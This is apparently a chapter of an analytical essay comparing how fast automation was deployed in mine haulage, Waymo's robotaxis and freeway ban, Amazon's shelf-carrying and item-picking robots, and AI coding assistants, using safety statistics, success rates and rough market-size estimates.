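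Almost nine months passed between the DMV's approval and the commission's. Waymo's cars already had a long record in other parts of the state, so institutions caused this delay more than the technology did, although it was short compared with the decade or so that the technology had needed. The government has also begun to make city streets slightly more like the controlled environment of a mine. Under California's new rules, local emergency officials can send companies an electronic message marking a temporary "do not enter" zone, and any car inside it has to leave, according to Sierra Daily News.

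### Why freeways came after streets

Mines and city streets differ in regularity, boundedness and the consequences of an error, so comparing them cannot show which factor matters most. Freeways help to separate these factors. They are more regular than city streets because traffic moves in one direction and there are no crossings, parked cars or children on bicycles. Robotaxis nevertheless started on city streets, so regularity alone does not determine the order of deployment.

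Errors are more dangerous on freeways. A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so at 65 miles per hour it has about 4.7 times as much as at 30. If it brakes at a steady 5 metres per second squared, it needs 84 metres to stop from 65 miles per hour and 18 metres from 30. A robotaxi that stops on a side street because it can't interpret the situation blocks a lane and annoys people, but one that stops in the middle lane of a freeway endangers its passengers and the drivers behind it.

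Waymo began offering the public driverless freeway rides in November 2025, five years after driverless service began on the streets of Phoenix. It was the first company in the United States to do so, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. Police1 reported that passengers could then ride 45 miles from San Francisco to San Jose's airport. This order fits the view that AI is deployed first where errors do less harm. It contradicts the view that regularity alone decides the order, because freeways are more regular than city streets. It is only one case, though, and a taxi company had other reasons to begin with streets, where nearly every trip starts and ends.

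Construction zones complicate the idea that freeways are regular. In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times in Phoenix and San Francisco. Some went past signs that marked a ramp as closed, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May, recalled the software in June and resumed the rides at the end of July.

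Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the company's recall documents list eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes two episodes that drew the DMV's attention. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed stretch of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

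On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Claims Journal, *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. It had offered them in five of the 13 areas where it operated (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The company says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the closed-lane events.

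As of 30 November, the ban was still in place and Waymo had no fix. The recall covers all 4,488 of its vehicles, and for now the remedy is to keep them off freeways. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and it has set no date for a decision. Rides on ordinary streets continue, and Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

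The freeway is mostly regular, with rare exceptions such as closed lanes, which are like the unusual welds in the earlier example but with workers standing in them. A mine would change the map and close the road in its dispatch computer, but Waymo doesn't control the contractors who close lanes on a public freeway.

### Why a safety record takes so long to build

Before a regulator or company removes the driver, it would like to know that the vehicle causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers do. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how much driving it would take to show this, using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

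Suppose deaths strike at random at a rate of r per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the machine's rate is no worse than the human one, the testers need a death-free distance so long that a machine with exactly the human rate would manage it only 5% of the time:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) / r = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

The rule of 3/n, which limits what a perfect test score can prove, applies to miles as well as to test questions. To show that they are at least as safe as human drivers, a hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years, or about 275 million miles, without a death. If one death occurs, the distance rises to about 435 million miles, because the test must then be long enough that a machine with the human death rate would be unlikely to have had one death or none. Measuring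 the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

All the companies with permits in California together logged a little over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. At that pace, testing on public roads would take about 30 years to reach 275 million miles. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week in paid service, so it covers that distance in about 16 months, but by then the cars are already in use.

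Less severe outcomes are more common, so they take less driving to measure. The table applies the same formula to the human crash rates that Waymo uses for the cities where it operates. The death rate is national and counts deaths, while the other rates count vehicles in crashes.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without a single event |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
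| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

A company can therefore show within months that its cars cause few injuries, but may need years to show anything about deaths. The problem is worse on freeways, which have a lower death rate per mile than other American roads because they have no junctions or pedestrians. Halving the human death rate doubles the miles a machine must drive to show that it matches that rate. In the break-even formula, freeways have a high L and a low h.

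### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure. Even with no deaths, that distance would show only that the death rate is below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the human average. Waymo says it has too few miles to detect a difference from human drivers in deaths, so it doesn't report them as a separate category.

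It does compare other crashes, using reports that American operators must file with the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For human drivers, Waymo's researchers use police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. They weight each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there, since busy districts have more crashes. They also raise the human injury figures to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, but do not adjust the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

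By this method, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes with any injury (841 fewer) than human drivers would have been over the same distance. They were also in 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes of this last kind, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Chance is very unlikely to explain that gap, because the 95% upper limit on the number expected at Waymo's underlying rate is below eight.

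The advantage varies by crash type and city. Injury crashes at junctions fell by 96%, while rear-end crashes fell by only 48%. Injury crashes fell by 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles.

Critics object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, that severe crashes are few, and that much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners, according to Quartz's summary of Los Angeles Times reporting. Waymo answers the last objection partly by publishing the data so that outsiders can repeat the calculation. In the company's June update, *From the road* (2026), Carol Flannagan, a professor at the University of Michigan's transport research institute, said that the consistency across cities supports Waymo's conclusions.

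The comparison itself also has weaknesses. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober person in a new car would be harder to beat. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's cars with recent models over 25 million miles and found 90% fewer injury claims. The human mileage figures are yearly averages, so they can't be adjusted for time of day. Waymo's cars often travel empty, so fewer people are inside to be hurt, although this can't explain the similar fall in airbag crashes. The totals also mix many versions of the software. A strict reading of Kalra and Paddock would restart the count with each new version, so no company could ever complete it.

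A crash record leaves out errors that happen to do no harm, so a car that drives through a closed lane past a road crew and hits nobody counts as a success. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses, mostly after the company said it had fixed the fault, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Two federal bodies are also investigating a January collision in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. California closed its freeways to Waymo's cars even though their average crash record was 82% better than that of human drivers.

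### Tests of driving before deployment

No test of city driving at the time could have predicted that driverless vehicles would reach mines before city streets. The most public test was the Urban Challenge, a 2007 race that the American defence research agency DARPA held on a closed air base in California. The cars had to obey traffic rules over about 60 miles of mock streets, among human drivers and other robots. Six of the eleven finalists finished. Driverless taxis were still 13 years away, but someone who read the result as a forecast would have expected them soon.

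California later required companies testing there to report each year how many miles they had driven and how often the safety driver took over, or "disengaged" the system, and people treated the results as a ranking. In the reports for 2019, Baidu averaged about 18,000 miles between disengagements and Waymo about 13,000, but Baidu had driven only 108,000 miles, with six disengagements, to Waymo's 1.45 million. Waymo is now the only company with a driverless service in California under the DMV's deployment permit, while Baidu's large service is in China. The American company Cruise reported nearly the same rate as Waymo for 2020, and it has since lost its permits for deployment and for testing without a driver.

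Disengagement reports were a poor measure of how well a system drove. Each company decided for itself which takeovers by the safety driver counted. Each also chose its own roads, so a firm could improve its figure by driving on easier streets. A cautious safety driver made the system look worse than a bold one did. Most disengagements would not have led to accidents even if the driver had not taken over. There was also no human rate to compare with, because a person driving an ordinary car has no system to disengage.

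Driving datasets are closer to ordinary capability benchmarks. KITTI, which researchers in Karlsruhe and Chicago released in 2012, scores software on how well it finds cars, cyclists and pedestrians in recordings from a car's cameras and laser scanner. Waymo published a larger set in 2019. Such tests helped researchers improve perception, but a recording doesn't react to the software's decisions, so a program that spots every cyclist may still pull out in front of one without affecting its score. KITTI also appeared four years after the first commercial driverless haul trucks, so it could not have predicted them.

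Waymo has built its own tests that include reactions. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, near Phoenix, in simulation and put the Waymo system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo published these results after its driverless service had opened, and the crashes came from a place the company already knew well.

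The first direct evidence of human-level city driving came from the service itself, when Waymo's researchers compared 7.1 million driverless miles with human crash rates in a paper published in 2024. This was about four years after deployment. Test scores can also mislead by reaching human level before a system is used, but here the necessary test was too long for anyone to run before deployment.

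### Two markets of very different size

City driving is by far the larger market. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so if robotaxis could serve one mile in fifty at $2 a mile, the U.S. market would be worth $128 billion a year. The mining market would be worth $22.5 billion a year, assuming 50,000 large haul trucks worldwide, which is a generous guess, and the earlier figure of about $450,000 a year in wages for each truck. Lower wages in some countries would reduce that total. These figures are rough, but no plausible change to them would make mining the larger market.

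Market size alone therefore predicts the wrong order, since mining, the smaller market, came first in both paid and unattended use. Market size may have affected the speed of growth. Waymo recently raised $16 billion to expand, a sum that would be hard to justify for haul trucks, and its fleet is already more than four times the number of trucks that Komatsu has fitted with FrontRunner since 2008. A mining company's decision depended on the savings at a single site, and it could make that decision alone.

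### The two deployments side by side

| | Mine haulage | City robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| First paid use | 2008 | 2018, with a safety driver |
| Unattended use | 2008 | 2020 |
| Majority use | Not reached worldwide | Not reached |
| Task environment | Engineered: closed site, one controller, transmitters on other vehicles | Natural, bounded by the operational design domain |
| Cost of an error | Mostly machinery and lost production, rarely lives | Injury or death of passengers and strangers |
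| Market size | Roughly $20 billion a year worldwide | More than $100 billion a year in the United States |
| Human-level test results | No accepted test | No accepted test beforehand; crash comparison in 2024 |

The robotaxi dates are Waymo's, and they depend on what counts as the start. A limited group of Phoenix passengers rode without a safety driver before the public did, and counting those rides could move the start of unattended use to 2019, still 11 years after the mines. My most contestable rating is the harm from an error in mines. A truck that carries 290 tonnes is deadlier than a taxi, and I rate its errors as less harmful only because the mine keeps people out of its way. If the rating instead assumed an unfenced mine, the two deployments would tie on harm, and the engineered environment would have to explain the whole gap between their dates.

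## Warehouse robots that carry shelves and robots that pick items

Mines and city streets differ in owner, regulator and customer, and any of these could account for part of the twelve-year gap between the deployment of driverless vehicles in the two places. Amazon's warehouses allow a closer comparison because one company runs both the robots that carry shelves and the robots that pick items, often in the same building and under the same safety law. The first kind carries shelves to a workstation, where a worker, or in a few places a robot arm, takes out the item a customer has ordered.

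Amazon has more than a million robots and 1.5 million workers (Wilkins, 2026, *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots*). Most of the robots only move things. Amazon Robotics vice president Scott Dresser told Ars Technica in October 2026 that the company had only a few thousand arms that grasp goods or parcels. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) summarised the interview in *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026).

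### Bringing the shelf to the worker

In a conventional warehouse, the people who fill orders spend much of the day walking between aisles. Kiva Systems, an American company founded in 2003, sold robots that brought the shelves to them instead. The office-supplies chain Staples was among its first customers, around 2006, and the pharmacy chain Walgreens followed. Amazon bought Kiva in 2012 for $775 million and later renamed it Amazon Robotics. Amazon deployed its millionth robot in mid-2025.

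The system works like this:

1. A grid of small printed markers covers the floor. A camera under the robot reads the marker below it, so the robot knows which square it is on and which way it faces. Between markers it only has to measure its own movement over a metre or so.
2. The shelves come in standard units, called pods, that stand on legs. The robot drives underneath a pod, lifts it and carries it off.
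3. The grid lies inside an area closed to people, who work at stations around the edge. If something falls on the floor, a worker can go in to fetch it while the software keeps robots away from that part.
4. A central computer gives each robot a route and reserves the squares along it for that robot alone.

These steps reduce the task to a routing problem. The computer knows where every robot and pod is, nothing else moves on the grid, and each move ends on a numbered square. Driving on a warehouse floor is therefore easy in most of the ways that Russell and Norvig's table lists taxi driving as hard. Mine operators also engineer their roads to make automation easier, but Kiva's customers could standardise the load as well.

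The routing problem is still large, because 500 robots can be arranged on 10,000 squares in nearly 10^2,000 ways, too many for any computer to search for the best joint plan. With reservations, the computer can avoid this search by planning one robot at a time and treating the squares it has already reserved as walls. The resulting plan may take a few seconds longer than the best one, but it is safe.

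Much of the remaining gain comes from choosing which pods to fetch. Amazon scatters each product over many pods, and *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers* (2023) describes how the company redesigned the software that decides which units, on which pods, should fill an order. Suppose a customer orders a toothbrush and a book, and the building has toothbrushes on 40 pods and the book on three. If one of those three pods also holds a toothbrush, a robot can bring both items in one trip.

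Because every grid is alike, Amazon can use the same robot in many buildings. Its second-generation model, Hercules, lifts about 567 kilograms, is 20 centimetres high, down from 30, and has half as many parts as its predecessor. Amazon installed it at six European sites within three months in 2017, according to Huxiu. It was still in use in 2026 at the centre in Kent, Washington, that Stroh toured for *Behind the scenes of Amazon’s automated Washington warehouse* (2026). In the break-even formula, reusing the robot spreads its design cost over many buildings, but Amazon still has to pay for a grid and pods in each one.

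Amazon announced Proteus, a carrying robot for areas where people walk, in 2022, after ten years of moving loads with Kiva's machines. By June 2026, Proteus was at 25 American sites and moved carts only in the dock areas, according to The Star's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in $12 billion Europe push* (2026). A version that can cross the whole warehouse floor is due in Europe in the first half of 2027.

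Comparing Proteus with Hercules is the closest thing in this industry to a controlled experiment. The two robots have the same owner and do the same job, but Proteus works on floors open to people, and it was deployed later and on a far smaller scale. Letting people onto the floor increases both the difficulty of the setting and the harm an error would do, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

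### Why it is hard to take one item out of a bin

Amazon's older pods are fabric bookcases about 2.5 metres tall, divided into bins that typically hold two to eight items each, some of which may be identical. Elastic bands stretch across the front of each bin. Taking out one item involves a chain of steps, which Park, Kulick and colleagues, in *Vulcan Pick*, describe for an arm that Amazon built for the job:

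1. Find the item. A building holds millions of different products and new ones keep arriving, so engineers can't prepare a model of each in advance. The system has to recognise the product from a few photographs, without scanning a barcode.
2. Clear the way. A second arm hooks the elastic bands and holds them aside, and can crush an item that is in the path of the hook.
3. Choose where to hold it. A suction cup needs a flat patch, but many items stand with their narrow side facing out, as books do. The lip of the bin and a metal frame block some of the angles.
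4. Pull it out alone. In a box that is open at the top, gravity keeps the other items down while the arm lifts one. On a shelf the item comes out sideways and can drag its neighbours with it.
5. Adjust as things move. The target may slide or tip over as soon as the cup touches it, which makes the first photograph out of date.
6. Catch it. An item loses its support when it leaves the bin, so the engineers placed a small conveyor just below to receive it.

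The errors accumulate. A robot that got each of six steps right 98% of the time would finish only 89% of its picks.

The carrying robots made some of these steps harder. The bands keep items from falling out while a robot moves the pod, and Amazon packs the bins tightly to save space. Workers could cope with both. Whether an environment counts as engineered therefore depends on the machine, since the pod is a regular object for the robot that lifts it but an irregular one for the arm that reaches inside.

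### The Picking Challenge

From 2015 to 2017 Amazon ran public contests for robots that pick items. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) reports on the first one, in which 26 teams had 20 minutes to take 12 items from a Kiva pod. The winners, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten correct items and one wrong one. Together, the teams picked 36 correct items, and about half scored zero.

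The contest was easier than warehouse work. Teams knew the 25 possible products in advance, and the contest used only the pod's central 12 bins. Even so, some copies of the same rubber duck came in a plastic bag and others didn't, which made a large difference to the robots' vision. The organisers let teams choose the version they preferred, which isn't possible in a warehouse.

Press reports credited Team Delft, the Dutch winner of the 2016 Amazon Picking Challenge, with about 100 items an hour, compared with about 400 for a person. The team's own paper, *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (Hernandez, Bharatheesha and colleagues, 2016), reports that the robot put 11 of 12 items onto a shelf in 7 minutes 10 seconds, or 92 an hour. It picked 9 of 12 items from the shelf in 14 minutes 45 seconds, or 37 an hour. The press figure is therefore close to the robot's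 rate for putting items away but more than double its rate for picking them. According to Park and colleagues, the winners of the last contest, in 2017, grasped items successfully 72% of the time and took 30 seconds per attempt, which works out to about 86 items an hour.

Someone who used these scores as a forecast in 2017 would have correctly expected people to keep picking items from Amazon's shelves for years. This is some evidence that benchmarks can predict deployment, which the driving tests of the same period did not provide. But they would probably not have guessed that robot arms would soon be handling millions of Amazon's parcels a day.

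### A robot that can choose the easiest parcel

By 2021 Amazon was using a robotic arm called Robin, which takes parcels from a pile on a conveyor belt, scans them and puts them one at a time on small mobile robots that carry them off for sorting. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, trained a model on about 394,000 past picks to estimate whether a planned grasp would hold. In a test of roughly 180,000 picks, Robin's success rate was 95.02% with hand-written rules and 96.20% when the model helped rank the possible grasps, a 23.7% drop in failures. At 5 million parcels a day, Robin's peak at the time, that is about 59,000 fewer failed picks a day.

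Parcels are more uniform than the goods inside them. Most have flat, rectangular faces, which suit a suction cup, and the packaging protects the contents. But some are soft bags, many lie half buried, and the robot can't tell how heavy one is before lifting it.

Robin also has more freedom than an arm that fills orders, because it has to clear the whole pile and can do so in any order. It can start with a large flat box on top, and once that is gone, a crumpled bag underneath may be easy to pick too.

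Success rates also depend heavily on the conditions in which they are measured. In a larger trial across the fleet, the best version of the learned ranking raised success from 92.28% to 93.73%, while Li and colleagues report 98% for more than 200 million picks in production. These three results for the same arm span about six points, several times the improvement from better software. In the smaller test, the robots chose contact points at random near the middle of the parcel to avoid favouring one planning method, so the test did not reproduce normal operation.

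*Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) later reported that Robin had handled more than 2 billion parcels. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) reports that further work on Robin reduced failed picks by 20% over two million picks in test cells that resemble the warehouse.

### Putting items on the shelf

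People stow goods, or load them into the pods, by hand more than 14 billion times a year, according to *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025). In the robotic system it describes, one person serves three robot cells, checking each item for damage, taking out unsuitable goods such as liquids, and feeding the rest into the cells. Each cell keeps up to 32 items in a rack. When a pod arrives, the software compares these with as many as 52 bins, or up to 1,664 pairings, and looks for those that are likely to work quickly. The gripper then pushes the bin's contents aside with a thin metal plank and feeds the new item in on small conveyor belts.

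Human observers checked the results of 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse:

| Outcome | Share of attempts | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85.86% | Nothing |
| Item did not go in, and the robot kept hold of it | 9.31% | Time, since the item returns to the rack |
| An item fell to the floor | 3.77% | A worker's time, sometimes a broken item |
| Other defects, such as an item sticking out of its bin | 0.82% | Possible trouble when the pod moves |
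| Damage | 0.24% | A replacement |

The robot succeeded in 90.7% of attempts when it put the item into free space in the bin, but in only 66.7% when it first had to push other items aside.

In March 2025, each robot cell stowed 224 items an hour, and each person on the same floor stowed 243. One person feeds three cells, so the robots stow up to 672 items per hour of that person's work, almost three times the rate by hand. This figure leaves out the work of the technicians who clear jams. In a separate test at one cell, a learned model for choosing the pairings raised the rate by another 7%.

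The robot came close to human speed. The comparison gives little information about errors, and the break-even formula also needs the rate at which people drop and damage items. If robots made all 14 billion stows at the rates in the table, they would drop about 530 million items a year and damage about 34 million. Hudson and colleagues write that damage has to stay very low for the system to be commercially viable.

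### What counts as a successful pick

A robot filling an order has to pick the exact item the customer bought, such as a pair of earphones from a bin that may also hold the same earphones in another colour. Amazon's picking arm, Vulcan Pick, began filling real orders in October 2024 at a single station, for about six hours each weekday. It processed more than 12,000 requests in six months, an average of about 15 an hour, though this includes the early weeks, when engineers were still fixing faults.

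Park and colleagues report that the warehouse software assigned 6,561 requests to the arm from January to March 2025. In 1,404 cases the arm did not try to pick up the item, mostly because the software could not identify it with confidence or find a safe way to grasp it. The arm made 5,157 attempts, and 4,690 succeeded.

| Successes divided by | Number | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to extract an item | 5,157 | 90.9% |
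| Requests assigned to the arm | 6,561 | 71.5% |
| All customer requests, if four in five reach the arm | about 8,200 | 57% |
| All customer requests, if half reach the arm | about 13,100 | 36% |

The headline figure of more than 90% is correct for attempts, and it is useful to an engineer who wants to know how well the gripper works. A warehouse manager deciding how many people to keep at the manual stations needs the figures further down.

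The last two rows are estimates that depend on a filter that screens requests before they reach the arm. Warehouse cameras already photograph the bins to track their contents. The filter uses these photos to check that the item is identifiable, is not blocked by other things, has room to move over the lip of the bin, and can be held by suction. If an item fails any of these tests, a person picks it.

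Before the engineers added the filter, more than 60% of requests ended without an attempt. Afterwards, fewer than 20% did. If the arm succeeded on 91% of its attempts in both periods, its success rate on assigned requests would have doubled, from about 36% to more than 70%, without the arm getting any better at picking. The engineers did what the firm in the earlier example did when it sent its unusual welds to a person.

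A filter only removes requests, so it can't add completed picks. If the arm had not improved, it would still have completed about 36% of all customer requests, and the filter would have let through about half of them. Park and colleagues say the system handles up to 80% of requests, which would mean the arm completed 57% of all requests. The arm did improve over the months, so the true share probably lies between 36% and 57%.

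In May 2025, Amazon said that its Vulcan robot could pick and stow about 75% of the types of items in its warehouses, at speeds comparable to those of its workers. The share of orders Vulcan could handle may be different, because a type that sells ten thousand times a day counts the same in the 75% figure as one that sells once.

Failed attempts also differ in how much they matter. In about two thirds of the 467 failures, the item simply stayed in the bin, and a person could pick it later. In the other 164, or about 3.2% of all attempts, the arm pulled out more than one item, took the wrong one, dropped something outside the conveyor or damaged an item. These failures are closer to the uncaught errors in the break-even formula.

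Refused requests also create extra trips, because the robot that has brought the whole pod to the arm's station must then take it to a manual one. Enough of these trips can congest the floor, so a better filter would make the carrying robots more efficient as well.

### Changing the bin

In the break-even formula, a higher human cost per task also makes a robot easier to justify. At its sites in Spokane, Washington, and Hamburg, Amazon first used Vulcan on the rows where human work is slowest and most tiring. These are the top rows of the pods, about 2.4 metres up, where a worker needs a stepladder, and the rows just above the floor. Hudson and colleagues estimate that if robots stowed only the top rows, people would stow 4.5% faster overall.

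Amazon has also changed the containers its robot arms pick from. In a newer storage system called Sequoia, mobile robots carry goods in totes, which are identical, rigid plastic boxes with open tops. An arm called Sparrow picks from them using a camera and suction cups. *The Box Does Half the Picking*, from the newsletter atomsfrontier (2026), argues that the box was a bigger advance than the arm. According to Amazon, Sequoia stores incoming goods up to 75% faster and speeds up order processing by up to 25%. These gains come from the whole system, so they don't show how much the totes help with picking, but Amazon's use of totes is consistent with the view that changing the environment can be cheaper than improving the robot.

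The British online grocer Ocado has gone further by using no aisles or shelves. It stacks its totes up to 21 deep in one large grid, and thousands of robots run across the top and lift them out. Other suppliers, including Covariant, Berkshire Grey and RightHand Robotics, sell arms for picking from conveyors and containers, where gravity helps and the arm can work from above.

Amazon's 2026 plans still favour the simpler tasks. It expects to more than double its number of robotic arms that year, according to Huxiu, but from a base of only a few thousand, and it will expand Vulcan in 2027. STARK, a robot that lifts and moves whole totes, should reach 15 European sites by 2027. Some announced robots do not reach routine use. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system of several arms working together, in October 2025. By 25 February 2026 Amazon had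 added a note to the article saying that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations, though the underlying technology would still be used elsewhere.

### General-purpose robot models

The robots described so far depend on software that engineers wrote or trained for one job. A newer approach starts from a large model trained on many kinds of robot task, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. If such models worked well in any setting, engineering the environment would matter much less.

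Siemens tried this in a factory in Erlangen, Germany, and described the results in *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026). The job is similar to warehouse work. Two arms had to take a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and fit it into a box that already held the product, so that the lid would close flat. The engineers fine-tuned a general model called Pi0.5 on 2,535 demonstrations, which people recorded in about ten hours by steering the arms remotely.

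The final success rates fell short of expectations. In 65% of the failed trials, some of the bag's contents ended up on top of the product, and in 23% the arm had picked up several bags. The team also simplified the setting, a common remedy. It added lamps to keep the light steady, fixed the box and the bin in place, and skipped shaking the bag, as a person would do, because the model has no memory and had trouble with repeated movements. The researchers had only about two weeks on site, so the trial doesn't show what a longer effort could achieve.

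Amazon's engineers had a more encouraging result with learned movement for Vulcan. In early tests on real robots, a policy trained in simulation picked about as successfully as their hand-written methods and could recover from some near-failures. However, its failures are hard to explain. An engineer can often repair a fault in a hand-written rule directly, but has to retrain a learned policy and check that it still does everything else. In a warehouse that handles millions of items, this makes rare errors harder to fix.

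### What a mistake costs

A carrying robot that loses its position usually stops, and the others can go round it. If a pod tips or something falls out, it makes a mess on a floor where nobody is standing. The main danger to people is being hit by a robot carrying half a tonne, which is rare because the area is closed. As with haul trucks, the owner has paid for an environment that limits the harm from errors.

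Picking mistakes vary more in severity. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025), an Amazon study of arms that pick from totes, ranks them. If the item stays in the tote undamaged, little is lost, because the arm can try again. A dropped item may get in the way of other robots or need a person to remove it. Picking two items at once causes errors further down the line, and a damaged item has to be replaced. Injury is a smaller concern as long as people stay out of the arm's reach, but the risk limits how closely people and arms can work together. Aaron Parness, a director at Amazon, says that when ordinary industrial robots meet something unexpected, they either make an emergency stop or smash through it.

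Few of these mistakes cost more than some tens of dollars, which favors early deployment, but each pick is also worth very little. Suppose a worker who costs $25 an hour picks 250 items an hour, or 10 cents an item, and a robot does it for 5 cents. If a harmful mistake costs $2 on average, the 5-cent saving covers a rate of such mistakes at most 2.5 percentage points above a person's. Vulcan's 3.2% would be too high unless people made such mistakes on at least 0.7% of their picks.

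A mistake in the invoice example cost ten times as much, yet the firm could tolerate far more of them because each invoice saved $7. A forecast that ranks applications by the cost of each mistake, without dividing by the saving per task, would therefore put item picking far too early.

### How much the work is worth

A rough calculation suggests that carrying and picking have markets of similar size. People stow 14 billion items a year by hand, and the calculation assumes that they also pick each one once. If a worker who walks the aisles picks 100 items an hour and one at a station picks 300, the carrying robots save about 93 million hours a year, or $2.3 billion at $25 an hour. The remaining station work would take 47 million hours of picking and, at 243 items an hour, 58 million hours of stowing, which together cost about $2.6 billion.

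Only the 14 billion and the 243 come from Amazon's researchers, and the other numbers are guesses. Those guesses would have to be wrong by a large factor for market size to explain why robots carried shelves so much earlier than they picked items. Both markets are also much larger worldwide, since other retailers have warehouses.

### Dates and ratings

| | Carrying shelves | Picking items |
|---|---|---|
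| First paid use | About 2006 | By 2020 from open containers; 2025 from crowded shelves |
| Unattended use | About 2006 | The same dates, for items that the robot accepts |
| Majority use | Not reached worldwide | Not reached |
| Task environment | Engineered: floor markers, standard pods, area closed to people | Natural on fabric shelves; partly engineered with totes and filters |
| Cost of an error | Low: delay, a spill | Low in dollars, high relative to the value of a pick |
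| Market size | Roughly $2 billion a year at Amazon | Roughly $1 billion a year at Amazon, more than twice that with stowing |
| Human-level test results | No accepted test | Stowing: near human speed in 2025; picking: none |

Amazon mostly uses its own robots, so "paid use" here means routine use on real orders or a sale to another firm. The date for carrying is based on Staples. The earlier date for picking is based on suction arms that other companies sold for work with open containers. The later one is based on Amazon's announcement of Vulcan as a working system rather than on its six-month trial. Neither picking date is based on Robin, because it handles parcels rather than goods.

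Amazon, which bought Kiva, says that robots of all kinds play a part in 75% of its customer orders, so robots probably do more than half of the carrying in its warehouses. They do less than half worldwide, where many warehouses are too small to justify the cost of a grid. Robots began picking items about 14 years after they began carrying shelves if picking from an open container counts, and about 19 years after if only picking from a crowded shelf does.

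## Coding assistants

Coding assistants went from suggesting a line of code to editing whole projects in about four years. Programmers already kept their work in a form that a machine could read, run and check, so companies had little to rebuild. Amazon, by contrast, needed more than a decade to get from robots that carry shelves to robots that pick items, and it changed its bins and buildings along the way.

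### From autocomplete to agents

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects, previewed an assistant called Copilot in June 2021 and put it on sale a year later for $10 a month. Copilot ran on Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained on public code. As a programmer typed, Copilot suggested the next line or few lines, which the programmer could accept by pressing a key.

GitHub later reported that users accepted nearly 30% of the suggestions, which was enough to make the tool worthwhile. If a programmer takes two seconds to glance at a suggestion and saves 20 seconds when it is good, the tool saves time overall as long as more than one suggestion in ten is good. For a programmer who costs $75 an hour, the monthly subscription costs the same as eight minutes of work.

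In a large yearly survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the share of respondents using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024, passing half between the two surveys. Our World in Data, a research site that charts the results, warns that the sample isn't random, since frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. A more representative sample might not show majority use until 2025.

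By then the product was changing from autocomplete to agents, which carry out a whole task:

1. The programmer describes the change in plain language.
2. The agent searches the project's files and reads the relevant ones.
3. It edits the files and runs the project's automatic tests.
4. If a test fails, it uses the error message to try again.
5. It opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the project. By custom, a colleague reviews it first.

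Anthropic opened its agent, Claude Code, to the public in May 2025, and OpenAI and GitHub launched similar products that month. Claude Code was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, according to a company statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes. Its weekly users had doubled in six weeks.

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37% of respondents used agents daily at work in April 2026, up from 14% in 2025. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of new pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the real share is probably higher.

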